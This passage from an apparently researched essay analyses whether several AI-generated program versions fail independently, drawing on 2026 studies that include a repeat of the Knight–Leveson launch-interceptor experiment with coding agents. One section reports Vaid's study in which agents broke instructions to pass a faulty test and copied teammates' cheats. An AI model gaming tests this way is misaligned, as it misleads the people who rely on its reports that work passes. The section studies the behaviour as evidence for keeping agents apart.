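They call the poor result for similar proposals a "popularity trap", because the models often produced similar but wrong code. The danger to an N-version system is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because such a system compares outputs instead of program texts. Ten nearly identical repairs also amount to little more than one attempt. The good result for varied proposals relied on the project's tests to identify which of the ten was right, and a voter in service has no such tests.

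### When every sample agrees

Testers without an oracle can still compare several programs from one model. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs give different outputs on a random input. Its error is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. If two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the probability of that is at most twice the error. Therefore

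**error ≥ incoherence / 2.**

If two programs written by a model disagree on 10% of inputs, for example, they are wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. Their disagreement rate sets no upper limit on their error rate, because programs that always agree may all be wrong.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They drew ten programs per task from each model and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Among tasks where they found any wrong output, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. In the remaining third or so, they found errors but no disagreement. (The paper's summary speaks of detecting two thirds of incorrect programs, but these rates count tasks.)

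On MBPP, the programs were wrong on 30% of inputs on average, and on 19% in tasks where they showed no disagreement. On HumanEval, the figures were 11% and 5%. Agreement is therefore evidence that the programs are correct, but much weaker evidence than it would be if they failed independently. Some of the shared errors may come from vague task descriptions, where the programs implement one reading and the reference program another.

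Generating more programs exposed more of the tasks with errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs exposed 40% of these tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Making the model's choice of words more random also raised the detection rate, from 54% at the least random setting to 81% at the most random.

### Variants proved equivalent to one original

Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Galápagos*, used a language model to protect existing programs against faulty compilers. Their tool, also called Galápagos, works in four steps:

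1. It gives GPT-4o a function written in C and asks for different functions that do the same job, in C or in Go.
2. It compiles each variant and runs the project's tests.
3. It asks a formal equivalence checker to prove that the variant gives the same results as the original, and discards the variant if the proof fails.
4. It combines the original with the remaining variants and stops the program if their outputs ever differ.

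The third step matters because tests missed some differences. One variant of a function from a cryptography library passed the tests, but for one pair of inputs it returned about 7 billion where the original returned about 13 trillion. The checker proved 170 of the 600 variants of 30 functions equivalent to the originals. Some of the others may also have been correct, since the checker could not handle every instruction.

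Ron and colleagues tried the tool on three known faults in Clang, a widely used C compiler. In each case Clang mistranslated the original function but none of the variants, so the outputs differed and the program stopped instead of continuing with a wrong result. The variants avoided the faults because a compiler fault often depends on exactly how the code is written. The Boeing 777 gets similar protection by compiling the same source code with three different compilers.

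Neither arrangement protects against a mistake in the original source code. Galápagos treats the original function as the specification, so every variant it accepts has to reproduce the original's mistakes. If the original did not account for the fact that three points in a line can make an angle of zero, a variant that handled this case correctly would fail the equivalence check, and the tool would discard it.

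## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues tested which mistakes models make when they have only a specification to work from, which Galápagos cannot test because it starts from an existing program. They gave coding agents the launch interceptor specification from the Knight–Leveson experiment. Of the 48 programs that passed an acceptance test, 27 never failed on a million inputs, but 18 of the other 21 failed on the same 419 inputs because they made the same geometry mistake. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by a factor of only three.

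### Sixty-nine attempts at one program

A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, write code and run it. Ron and colleagues used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, including several versions each of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and the Chinese model Qwen. Each model wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, the language the students had used, for a total of 69 attempts.

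Like the students, the agents received the original specification word for word, 15 example inputs with correct outputs, and a function for comparing numbers to six significant digits. A short prompt specified the format and deliverables but did not suggest any algorithm. The researchers wrote a new reference program in Python to serve as the oracle and checked it with 82 tests of boundary cases. They kept the original definition of failure.

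Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 of the 69 attempts did. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer, so most rejections had little to do with misunderstanding the problem. All six Cursor programs passed, as did 13 of 15 from Claude Code, 11 of 15 from Codex, 8 of 15 from Gemini and 10 of 18 from OpenCode. Agents did better in Python (18 of 23) and Rust (17 of 23) than in Pascal (13 of 23).

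### The same 419 inputs

Ron and colleagues ran the 48 versions on the same million random inputs and applied the original test of independence. The table gives the number of inputs on which at least two versions failed:

| Versions compared | Number of versions | Expected under independence | Observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.4 | 429 | 29.2 |
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 | 80.7 |
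| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 | 186.9 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 | 253.3 |

Independence fails in every row. The number 419 appears three times because the inputs are the same in each language. From the averages, percentiles and pairwise correlations that the researchers published, one can work out how the failures were distributed among the versions:

| Number of versions | Languages | Failures of each version | Which inputs |
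|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | All three | 0 | None |
| 16 | 8 Rust, 4 Python, 4 Pascal | 419 | The same 419 |
| 1 | Pascal | 969 | The same 419 and 550 others |
| 1 | Python | 10,469 | The same 419 and 10,050 others |
| 1 | Python | 435 | Shared with no other version |
| 2 | 1 Python, 1 Pascal | 10 | The same 10 for both |

This breakdown reproduces the average of 387.44 failures per version, the expected count of 115.36 and the 121 pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same inputs.

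The observed count for all 48 versions is 3.7 times the expected count, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio does not mean that the agents' failures were less dependent. The test counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or 18 do, so the 419 shared inputs add no more to the observed count for 48 versions than for 13. But the expected count rises with every version added, and about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences come from the worst program.

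Counting how often pairs of programs fail together avoids this problem. On average, two of the agents' programs failed together on 57 inputs per million, about 550 times as many as if they failed independently. For two of the students' programs, the average was 13 per million, about 36 times as many as if they failed independently.

Using different languages or harnesses made two versions only slightly less likely to fail on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 55% of those written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of those written in the same language. The figures were 55% for pairs produced with different harnesses and 65% for pairs produced with the same harness.

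Codex was the exception, because none of its 11 admitted programs failed in the million-input test. A vote among two Codex programs and any third program would therefore have been right on every input. But nobody could have known this before the test, just as a buyer in 1984 could not have picked out the students' best programs.

### The wrong circle

The shared mistake was in conditions 9 and 14. Condition 9 holds if some three points, separated by given numbers of other points in the list, cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 combines this with a similar test that uses another radius. To decide whether three points fit, a program needs the radius of the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead used the radius of the circle that passes through all three points.

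Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1).

- **The smallest circle containing them** has its centre at (2, 0) and a radius of 2. The first two points lie on the circle, and the third lies inside it, 1 from the centre.
- **The circle through all three** has its centre at (2, −1.5) and a radius of 2.5, because each point is 2.5 from that centre.

If the specified radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that computes the second circle wrongly reports that they don't, because 2.5 is larger than 2.2.

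For these three points, the mistake has no effect if the radius is below 2 or at least 2.5, because both circles then lead to the same answer. For any triangle whose angles are all 90 degrees or less, the two circles are the same, so the mistake has no effect there either. But the gap between the circles becomes very large when the triangle is nearly flat. Moving the third point to (2, 0.1) leaves the smallest circle with a radius of 2, while the radius of the circle through all three points grows to about 20.

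Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one of the faulty programs in Pascal. The program first checked that no two points were farther apart than the circle's diameter. The points in the example pass this check because the longest distance between them is 4 and the diameter is 4.4. The program made the mistake in its next step.

A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance test was unlikely to catch this fault. The wording of the conditions also helps to hide it. Condition 9 holds if at least one trio does not fit, so wrongly rejecting one trio doesn't change the result if another really is too spread out. This is the masking effect that Bishop described for an "or". It may also explain why the fault did not show up in condition 2, which applies the same test to consecutive points and usually has more trios to examine.

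### Was the specification to blame?

In their abstract, Ron and colleagues trace many of the coincident failures to places where the specification is particularly hard or ambiguous, and in their introduction they attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their fault analysis does not support blaming the specification for the wrong circle. The test in the specification, which Knight and Leveson printed in full, is whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle" of the given radius. The circle does not have to pass through them. This part of the problem is hard but not ambiguous, and in the fault analysis Ron and colleagues describe the shortcut as a mistake about circles.

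Knight and Leveson said much the same about the faults their students shared. A clearer sentence about circles might still have helped the agents, but whoever wrote it would have had to foresee the mistake.

The specification has a flaw in how it treats angles. Conditions 3 and 10 hold if three points make an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is an input and angles are in radians. Two lines meeting at a point form an angle on either side, and the two angles add up to 2π. The glossary in Knight and Leveson's specification lets the programmer measure either one. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, because if one angle is below π − ε, the other is above π + ε.

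The comparison function breaks this equivalence because it uses only six significant digits. Suppose ε is 3 and the smaller angle is 0.141592.

- A program that uses the smaller angle compares 0.141592 with π − 3, which is 0.141593 to six digits. The angle is smaller, so the condition holds.
- A program that uses the larger angle compares 6.141593 with π + 3, which is 6.141593 to seven digits. To six digits both are 6.14159, so the function treats them as equal and the condition does not hold.

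Both programs follow the specification, but the oracle uses the smaller angle, so it marks the program that doesn't use that angle as wrong. Ron and colleagues found this problem in programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These programs are probably the two versions that failed on the same ten inputs.

The ambiguity can explain at most those ten of the 429 coincident failures. The faulty Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, and eight of them failed on all of the other 419 inputs. The remaining faults were ordinary mistakes in particular conditions, such as measuring the distance to a line segment instead of to the whole line, or leaving out the rule for inputs with too few points. None of these faults made two versions fail together on any other input.

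### What a vote could correct

The 48 versions form 17,296 possible groups of three. A group is outvoted on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members have the circle fault, which 18 of the versions share:

1. The number of groups with three faulty versions is 18 × 17 × 16 / 6, or 816.
2. The number with two faulty versions is 153 pairs × 30 sound versions, or 4,590.
3. Together these make 5,406 groups, or 31% of the total, and each fails on 419 inputs. Averaged over all 17,296 groups, this comes to 130.96 failures.
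4. The two versions that share ten other failures belong to 46 groups together, which adds 0.03 to the average.

The result is 130.99, exactly the average that Ron and colleagues report. The other 11,844 groups never fail, which also matches their count. The circle fault was therefore responsible for practically every failure of the vote, as separating it from the other faults makes clear:

| Source of failure | One version, failures per million | Vote of three, failures per million |
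|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| All other inputs | 230.3 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting almost eliminated the failures that occurred in only one version, but reduced those from the circle fault by only a sixth. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, these 419 inputs have a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375, which is close enough to one half for a wrong majority to be common. Adding versions to the vote reduces these failures slowly, and a vote among five of these versions would still fail on about 111 inputs in a million.

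The threefold improvement also depends heavily on the worst program, which accounts for more than half of all individual failures. Leaving it out cuts the average for a single version to 173 but the average for the vote only to 123, so the improvement from voting drops from 3 times to 1.4. Leaving out the students' worst program reduced the improvement from 19 times to 11.

Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting helped on average, and it protected against the one very bad program. Someone who already had a typical version would have gained less, because more than half of the versions never failed and voting could at best match them.

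### Agents and students compared

The agents wrote better programs than the students but gained less from combining them:

| | Students, 1984 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Average failures of one version, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three, per million inputs | about 37 | 131 |
| Improvement from voting | about 19 times | about 3 times |

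Based on the more heavily rounded averages in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics, 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, voting reduced the students' failure rate by a factor of about 17. A single agent's program failed a little more than half as often as a student's, but three agents' programs voting failed more than three times as often as three students' programs voting. One would expect this if language models share more of their mistakes than people do.

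It is weak evidence for that claim, though, because the difference comes from one fault in one problem. If nine versions had contained the circle mistake instead of 18, the vote would have failed on about 36 inputs in a million, almost the same as for the students. Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. Ron and colleagues expect that another run would change the exact failure counts. The 18 versions are also not independent evidence, since the same model could contribute up to three of them.

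Ron and colleagues also used different inputs. They spread the coordinates evenly between −100 and 100, while Knight and Leveson had used a realistic pattern between −40 and 40. Derek Jones examined the effect of this choice in *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (Shape of Code, 2026) by rerunning four of the agents' programs with coordinates clustered around particular values, which placed the points closer together on average.

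| How Jones drew the coordinates | Average distance between two points | Failure rate of three programs, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, in both directions | 104 | 1.0 |
| Clustered near the centre in one direction | 89 | 2.0 |
| Clustered near one edge in both directions | 82 | 3.6 |
| Clustered near the centre in both directions | 73 | 3.9 |

The fourth program, in Python, failed less often with the clustered coordinates. Changing only the seed of the random number generator, which gives different inputs of the same kind, changed the number of failures by at most about 10–20%. A failure rate measured with one pattern of inputs can therefore be several times too high or too low for another, and comparing 387 with 700 gives little evidence of who programs better.

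The test inputs also affect which faults are found. Knight and Leveson rounded the coordinates to tenths, but the code that Shape of Code reproduces does not. Without rounding, two points will almost never coincide, and three will almost never lie exactly in a line. Unless another part of the generator adds such cases, the agents' programs hardly ever faced the special cases on which several students' programs had failed. The agents' programs may have handled these cases well, or shared further faults that the million inputs did not reveal.

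The new oracle makes less difference. On the 419 inputs, 30 versions agreed with it, and elementary geometry confirms that they were right. The oracle's handling of angles could have affected only a few of the counts that matter for the vote.

In *Reliability via N-version programming?*, published on Shape of Code a few days after the experiment appeared, Jones concluded that the agents were making similar coding mistakes across programs. He counted 424 to 426 coincident failures in each language, slightly more than the published 419. He saw no significant difference between the languages. The breakdown above is consistent with this, with at least one failure in 7 of 18 Python programs, 8 of 17 Rust programs and 6 of 13 Pascal programs. With so few programs, only a large difference would have been visible.

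He also thought that the agents' error rates looked much lower than the students'. He suggested that the students' inexperience was the reason, because later experiments with people had found lower rates too. But the average failure rates of single versions were higher in the later experiments, at 0.6% of inputs in the NASA experiment and 0.14% in Hong Kong, compared with 0.07% for Knight and Leveson's students. Those experiments used a harder problem, however, and most of the Hong Kong programs never failed.

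Jones ended by suggesting that generated code might not have to become as reliable as a compiler's output, as long as the companies that make models ensure that their models' mistakes are not correlated. In this experiment, a fault that each program had a good chance of avoiding still caused nearly a third of all votes to fail.

### Had the models seen the exercise before?

The launch interceptor problem is a well-known exercise, and its full specification has been in print since 1986. *Launch Interceptor Program*, a University of Utah document, adapts it for students writing in C. Two of the researchers behind the 2026 experiment work at KTH, a Swedish university where *Assignment #1* (2022) required every group in a software engineering course to write the program. The groups had to put their code on a development platform such as GitHub to receive a grade.

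At least one such solution is public. *Decide*, by Mannertorn, Næss and colleagues, is a complete Java program with tests for each condition. It follows a 2016 edition of the specification, adapted from the original by John Regehr and Martin Monperrus, who also worked on the 2026 experiment.

The models in the experiment may well have seen such solutions during training. Ron and colleagues list shared training text as a possible influence on their results, but they did not measure how much of that text concerned this problem. The students in 1984 could look up the geometry but had no public collection of solutions.

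Any correct solutions in the training text would have made the agents look more reliable than they would be on a new specification, and any solutions with the wrong circle would have spread that mistake to models from several companies. Programs that make only this mistake will fail on the same inputs however their authors came to make it, so the identical failures are not evidence of copying. A model could also have learned the standard formula for the circle through three points from any geometry text and applied it here without having seen a faulty solution.

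To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same agents an equally difficult specification that has never been published and have each agent attempt it several times. They would also need people to write programs for it, because the students in 1984 solved a different problem and their results would not be a fair comparison.

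## Mixing models, programming languages and human authors

Two studies from July 2026 went beyond one problem and one attempt per model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that voting gave less than half the gain expected from independent versions. Almeida and colleagues compared AI-written programs with older human-written ones on three problems and found that a human program and an AI program usually made a better pair than two human programs or two AI programs.

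### A test for each pair of programs

Nogueira and colleagues took their problems from PROBE, a collection of 1,651 programming-contest tasks. They dropped most tasks with short solutions, as well as tasks that models nearly always solved or nearly always failed, which show little about shared failures. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompts (a plain request, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for an unconventional solution). Together, the models wrote 900 programs per problem. They included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several smaller open models, but none of the most capable models of 2026.

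Each program first had to pass three basic tests, and 41% did not. The rest then went through ten ordinary tests for each problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest size allowed.

Knight and Leveson had tested all their versions for independence at once, but Nogueira and colleagues tested each pair. Suppose that one program fails F₁ of T tests, another fails F₂, and they fail O tests together. Under independence they should share E = F₁F₂/T failures, and the test statistic is

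**Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).**

For example, if one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, they would share an average of 3 × 4 / 10, or 1.2, failures by chance. If the second program fails all three tests that the first fails, Z is (3 − 1.2) / 0.75, or 2.4. Chance would produce that much overlap one time in 30. The formula accounts for each program's number of failures, so two bad programs do not count as dependent merely because both fail often.

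On ordinary tests, Z averaged 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, Z averaged 3.39, and 71.8% of pairs did so.

Z is a coarse measure with so few tests. If two programs each fail one of ten tests, and it is the same test, Z is 3, although this would happen by chance one time in ten. Z also grows with the number of tests, T. Dividing it by √(T − 1) gives a correlation coefficient of about 0.68 for the ordinary tests and about 0.77 for the edge cases. Failures were therefore more alike on edge cases, but by less than the rise in Z suggests.

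Changing the model made the most difference. Average Z was 0.36 lower for programs from different models than for those from the same model, while changing the prompt lowered it by only 0.03. Changing the programming language had a moderate effect. The program texts showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical, two C++ programs had an average similarity of 0.76 if they came from the same model and 0.55 if they came from different models. Asking for an unconventional solution barely changed how the programs looked or when they failed.

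### How much of the expected gain a vote delivers

Nogueira and colleagues also formed groups of three and five programs and had them vote. They took a separate vote on each test, and a group counted as correct on a problem only if a majority of its programs passed each one. The majority could consist of different programs on different tests. They then calculated redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivered. Suppose that a problem has 20 tests, that program A passes them all, and that programs B and C each fail two:

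1. One of the three programs is fully correct, so the average reliability of a single program is 0.333.
2. If B and C failed independently, they would both fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The vote would pass all 20 tests with probability 0.99²⁰, or 0.818.
3. Voting should therefore add 0.818 − 0.333, or 0.485.
4. Suppose that the vote is fully correct in 54 of 100 such groups. It has then added 0.54 − 0.333, or 0.207, and its effectiveness is 0.207 / 0.485, or 0.43.

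An effectiveness of 0.43 is also what Nogueira and colleagues found for three versions. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, and the groups did as follows:

| Versions in the group | Reliability, three versions | Effectiveness, three versions | Reliability, five versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
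| Different models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The baseline of 0.88 seems inconsistent with the study's other results. Of all the programs, 40.2% passed every test, and another 19.0% passed the three basic tests but only some of the others. So 68% of the admitted programs passed every test, not 88%. Averaging by problem instead of by program may explain some of the gap, or 0.88 may be the share of tests passed. It is safer not to read 0.88 as the chance that an admitted program has no faults.

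Same-model groups have the highest reliability in the table but the lowest effectiveness. This is because the three basic tests removed far more programs from weak models than from strong ones. If 70 programs from a strong model and 20 from a weak one pass, the strong model's programs can form 54,740 groups of three and the weak model's only 1,140, so 98% of the same-model groups come from the strong model. These groups do well because their members are good, and voting adds little. For each of the twelve models, effectiveness was higher in groups with other models than in groups of its own programs.

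Voting between two models was never as reliable as using the best model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The highest effectiveness, 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five, came from combining GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least. Combining two weak models could make results worse.

### Sixteen failure patterns with mostly one cause

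Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. One problem was to find which values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs for it failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs contained the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Different shortcuts of this kind give wrong answers for different grids, so the programs looked more diverse than they were.

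On another problem, 254 programs repeated a step K times when a single calculation would have been enough, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

In *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, his slides on the two July studies, Campos (2026) calls the differences between such failure patterns an "illusion of diversity". The differences are real for a voter, though, because if three programs share a misconception but fail on different inputs, the majority is still right, as it usually was with the students who compared cosines instead of angles. But a misconception that looked harmless in 30 tests may cause coincident failures on untested inputs.

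Stronger models also failed in less similar ways in this study, the opposite of what Goel and Kim and their colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. Simple faults such as the slow loop may explain the difference, because several weak models made them and strong ones did not. The trend may not continue among better models, since newer agents from several companies made the same circle mistake in the launch interceptor problem.

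### Human and AI programs for the same problems

Almeida and colleagues returned to the online judge that van der Meulen had used, whose programs date from before language models. They chose three problems:

- **3n+1** starts from a number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The program has to find the longest such sequence for any starting number between two given numbers.
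- **Factors and Factorials** asks how often each prime number occurs in the factorization of N!, the product of all whole numbers up to N.
- **Factovisors** asks whether n! is divisible by m.

They had 14 models write programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal. After removing programs that failed every test, they were left with 19,070 human programs and 40,500 from models. (Campos, a co-author, gives 49,500 in his slides, but the counts in the paper add up to 40,500.) A pair failed only if both programs failed, as in a two-channel reactor protection system.

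To imitate better development, Almeida and colleagues discarded the least reliable programs until the average failure rate of the rest reached a chosen level. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program:

| Problem | Average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
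| 3n+1 | 1 in 10 million | about 1,900 | about 11,500 | |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |
| Factovisors | 1 in a million | 330 | 657 | |

AI pairs gained more on 3n+1, while human pairs gained more on Factors and Factorials at the lowest failure rates. On Factovisors, which kind of pair gained more depended on the failure rate.

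The largest figures mostly reflect the number of faultless programs in each pool. A program that fails one test in 5,000 has a failure rate of 0.0002, so the average failure rate can drop to one in ten million only if almost every program left is faultless. For Factors and Factorials, the models wrote 1,205 faultless programs, and adding one program that fails a single test makes a pool of 1,206. If a pair can contain the same program twice, the only pair that fails is the flawed program with itself, so a pair fails 1,206 times less often than a single program, which is exactly the published figure. Similarly, the figure of 2,093 is the number of faultless human programs, 2,091, plus two flawed ones.

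On 3n+1, the models wrote 11,503 faultless programs, which again matches the improvement of about 11,500. People wrote 7,954, and their improvement of about 1,900 is roughly what four flawed programs would give if they all failed the same test. The gap between the two improvements therefore depends on a handful of failures and on the size of the pools. The figures at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 are better evidence, because many more failures remain at that level, and they suggest that the AI programs for 3n+1 shared fewer failures than the human ones.

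### Pairing a person with a model

A human program and an AI program usually made the best pair. On the 3n+1 problem, some of these pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's model was therefore negative, meaning that inputs that were hard for people tended to be easy for the AI models.

Almeida and colleagues warn that the most extreme ratios can mislead. When they paired human programs for 3n+1 with programs from open models that they ran themselves, the improvement ratio at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 was more than 2.9 million, compared with the 100,000 expected from independent failures. They call the figure deceptive because the human program provided nearly all of the pair's reliability. They also caution that a single kind of fault can dominate once few flawed programs remain.

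The gains were much smaller with the less reliable programs included. For models with adjustable randomness, pairing an AI program with a human one improved reliability by a factor of about 2.3 on 3n+1, 8.2 on Factors and Factorials and 15 on Factovisors. At the most random setting, pairing two AI programs improved it by factors of about 3.5, 1.2 and 4.7, respectively. More randomness made AI programs less alike, but it also produced fewer usable programs and did not make the AI-human pairs more reliable.

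The hard inputs for 3n+1 show how one oversight can affect thousands of tests. On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of those from commercial models. The tests paired first numbers from 1 to 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of these pairs. Many people had apparently assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from the open models often failed on these inputs too. The commercial models may have avoided this mistake because people have discussed this famous problem online for years, a possibility that Almeida and colleagues acknowledge for all three problems.

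On Factors and Factorials, the models did far worse than people. On at least 98 of the 99 tests, more than 20% of the commercial models' programs failed, and the same was true of the open models' programs. On most tests, between 5% and 20% of the human programs failed. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models did not follow the exact output format, which would make a program fail almost every test even if its arithmetic was right.

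The comparison favoured people in one respect. Almeida and colleagues kept each person's first program that passed at least one test, so someone who got the format completely wrong could learn from the judge's verdict and try again. The models had only one attempt at each program. But asking the models to correct their programs did not change the overall trends.

Campos asked how many solutions people still write themselves, a practical problem for human–AI pairs. If the programmer uses the same model that writes the other version, the pair may lose much of its advantage.

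### Are AI versions more alike than human ones?

Nogueira and colleagues did not include human-written programs in their comparison. Their test treats all inputs as equally hard, so human-written programs would probably fail it too, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave in 1985. The study shows that AI versions are far from independent, but not whether they are less independent than human-written ones.

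We can roughly compare students and coding agents on the launch interceptor problem if we measure effectiveness by failures per input instead of by whole problems. For the 1984 students, voting cut the average from 698 failures per million inputs to 37, where independence would have cut it to about 1. Voting therefore removed 661 of the 697 failures that independence would have removed, an effectiveness of 0.95. For the programs that Ron and colleagues collected from coding agents, it was 0.66. Without the worst program in each set, the figures are about 0.91 for the students and 0.29 for the agents. Voting was much less effective for the agents on this problem, almost entirely because of one fault. The measure is also forgiving, since the students scored 0.95 even though their votes still failed about 25 times as often as independence would predict.

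*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared how many different methods people and models used. Its measure estimates the number of distinct approaches in a set of programs, ranging from 1 if all the programs are alike to the total number of programs if they have nothing in common. The human solutions, about 25 for a typical problem, scored 14.3 on average. Fifty programs from the most varied of 24 models scored only 4.8.

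Pooling programs from all 24 models helped less than using one model with a suitable prompt, because the models tended to use the method most popular among people. Even the best prompting strategy reached only about 70% of the human score. These results are good evidence that models use a narrower range of methods than people do, but not that their programs share more failures. Two programs can use the same method and fail on different inputs, or use different methods and mishandle the same special case.

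Versions from one model are clearly more alike than versions from several models. But no study has established that versions from several models generally share more failures than versions by several people. The agents did worse than people on the launch interceptor problem, the models did better on 3n+1, and the results on the other two problems were inconsistent. All four are old public exercises, so they don't show how the comparison would turn out on a new specification.

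### Five versions by one developer

Jason Hickey, whose project Jones had cited on the mailing list, used several versions to find mistakes rather than to vote on the output. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes a drawing program that he built with Claude in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, along with a less complete browser version. The work took him an estimated 120 to 160 hours over seven weeks of evenings. All five versions read the same 23,000-line specification of the program's panels, tools and menus, and build much of their interface directly from it.

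Hickey compared the versions by working through numbered lists of actions in each one. In one test, he chose a green, reduced its saturation to zero and raised it again. The Python and Rust versions returned red, because they had reset the hue when the colour became grey. The Swift and OCaml versions returned the original green. The specification did not cover this case, so Hickey added a rule.

Voting would not have settled this case, because the four full versions were split two against two. In a similar case with printing inks, three of the four erased the other ink values when black reached 100%. Only one kept them so that the user could get the colour back, and a vote would have rejected it, although Hickey decided that it was right. A vote would, however, have corrected the Python version when it alone discarded a colour code that the user had typed in.

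Jones found that adding a second version revealed most of the gaps in the specification. A third exposed some subtler ones, and further versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had reached every program. He concluded from the project that the question of correctness had moved from the code to the specification.

Thomas pointed out that this was not N-version programming as its inventors conceived it, and that Hickey did not claim high dependability. The versions were not developed separately, as the original method required. One developer directed them all, they used the same interpreter or translations of it, and he usually carried changes from one version to the next in a fixed order. Claude also kept 57 notes on earlier decisions and corrections, which it read in later sessions. Hickey acknowledges that the shared specification and training text weaken independence. His project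 shows that one person can now produce several versions of a large program, but it does not measure how often they fail together.

### Keeping agents apart

Agents can influence one another through a common code repository, stored notes, messages or a test report that includes another agent's program. The experiment in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) does not allow any generated program to serve as input, context or an intermediate step for another. Each program comes directly from the same frozen specification.

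The rule matters because agents can pick up bad solutions from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the instructions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Many cheated even after seeing a cheat that the system had rejected. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat.

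Vaid studied rule-breaking rather than honest mistakes, so the experiments do not show how readily a misunderstanding about circles would spread. But a shared record could plausibly spread mistakes as well as rule-breaking, and in Salako and Strigini's model it would be a common influence. Comparing the program texts might not reveal that influence, because in one of Vaid's experiments every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

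Separate sessions prevent this kind of copying, but two sessions of the same model still use the same weights, so isolation cannot remove mistakes that the model is likely to make every time. Nogueira and colleagues found that using different models helps with those mistakes, but only partly.

Isolation can also conflict with forced diversity. In one of their strategies, Jangra and Muresan showed a model its earlier solutions and asked for a different one. This encourages new methods but exposes each new version to any misreading in the old ones. A coordinator could instead assign each agent a different algorithm without showing it another agent's program, much as Chen and Avizienis did with their student teams in 1977. Jangra and Muresan found that models could follow such directions, but the models' programs still varied less than people's.

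## Shared errors in specifications, tests and proofs written by language models

A formal proof covers every input that the specification allows, which neither a vote nor a set of tests can do, but it shows only that the program meets the specification. Language models now write the specification, the program and the tests for the same task, so one misreading can end up in all three. The proof then succeeds and the tests pass even though the program is wrong. Experiments in 2026 found that models often miss a program's error if they see the program before writing the specification or tests meant to check it.

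### A successful proof about the wrong circle

A function might take three points and a radius r, and return true if the points fit inside a circle of that radius. A formal specification of this function has a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the code meets the postcondition whenever the precondition holds.

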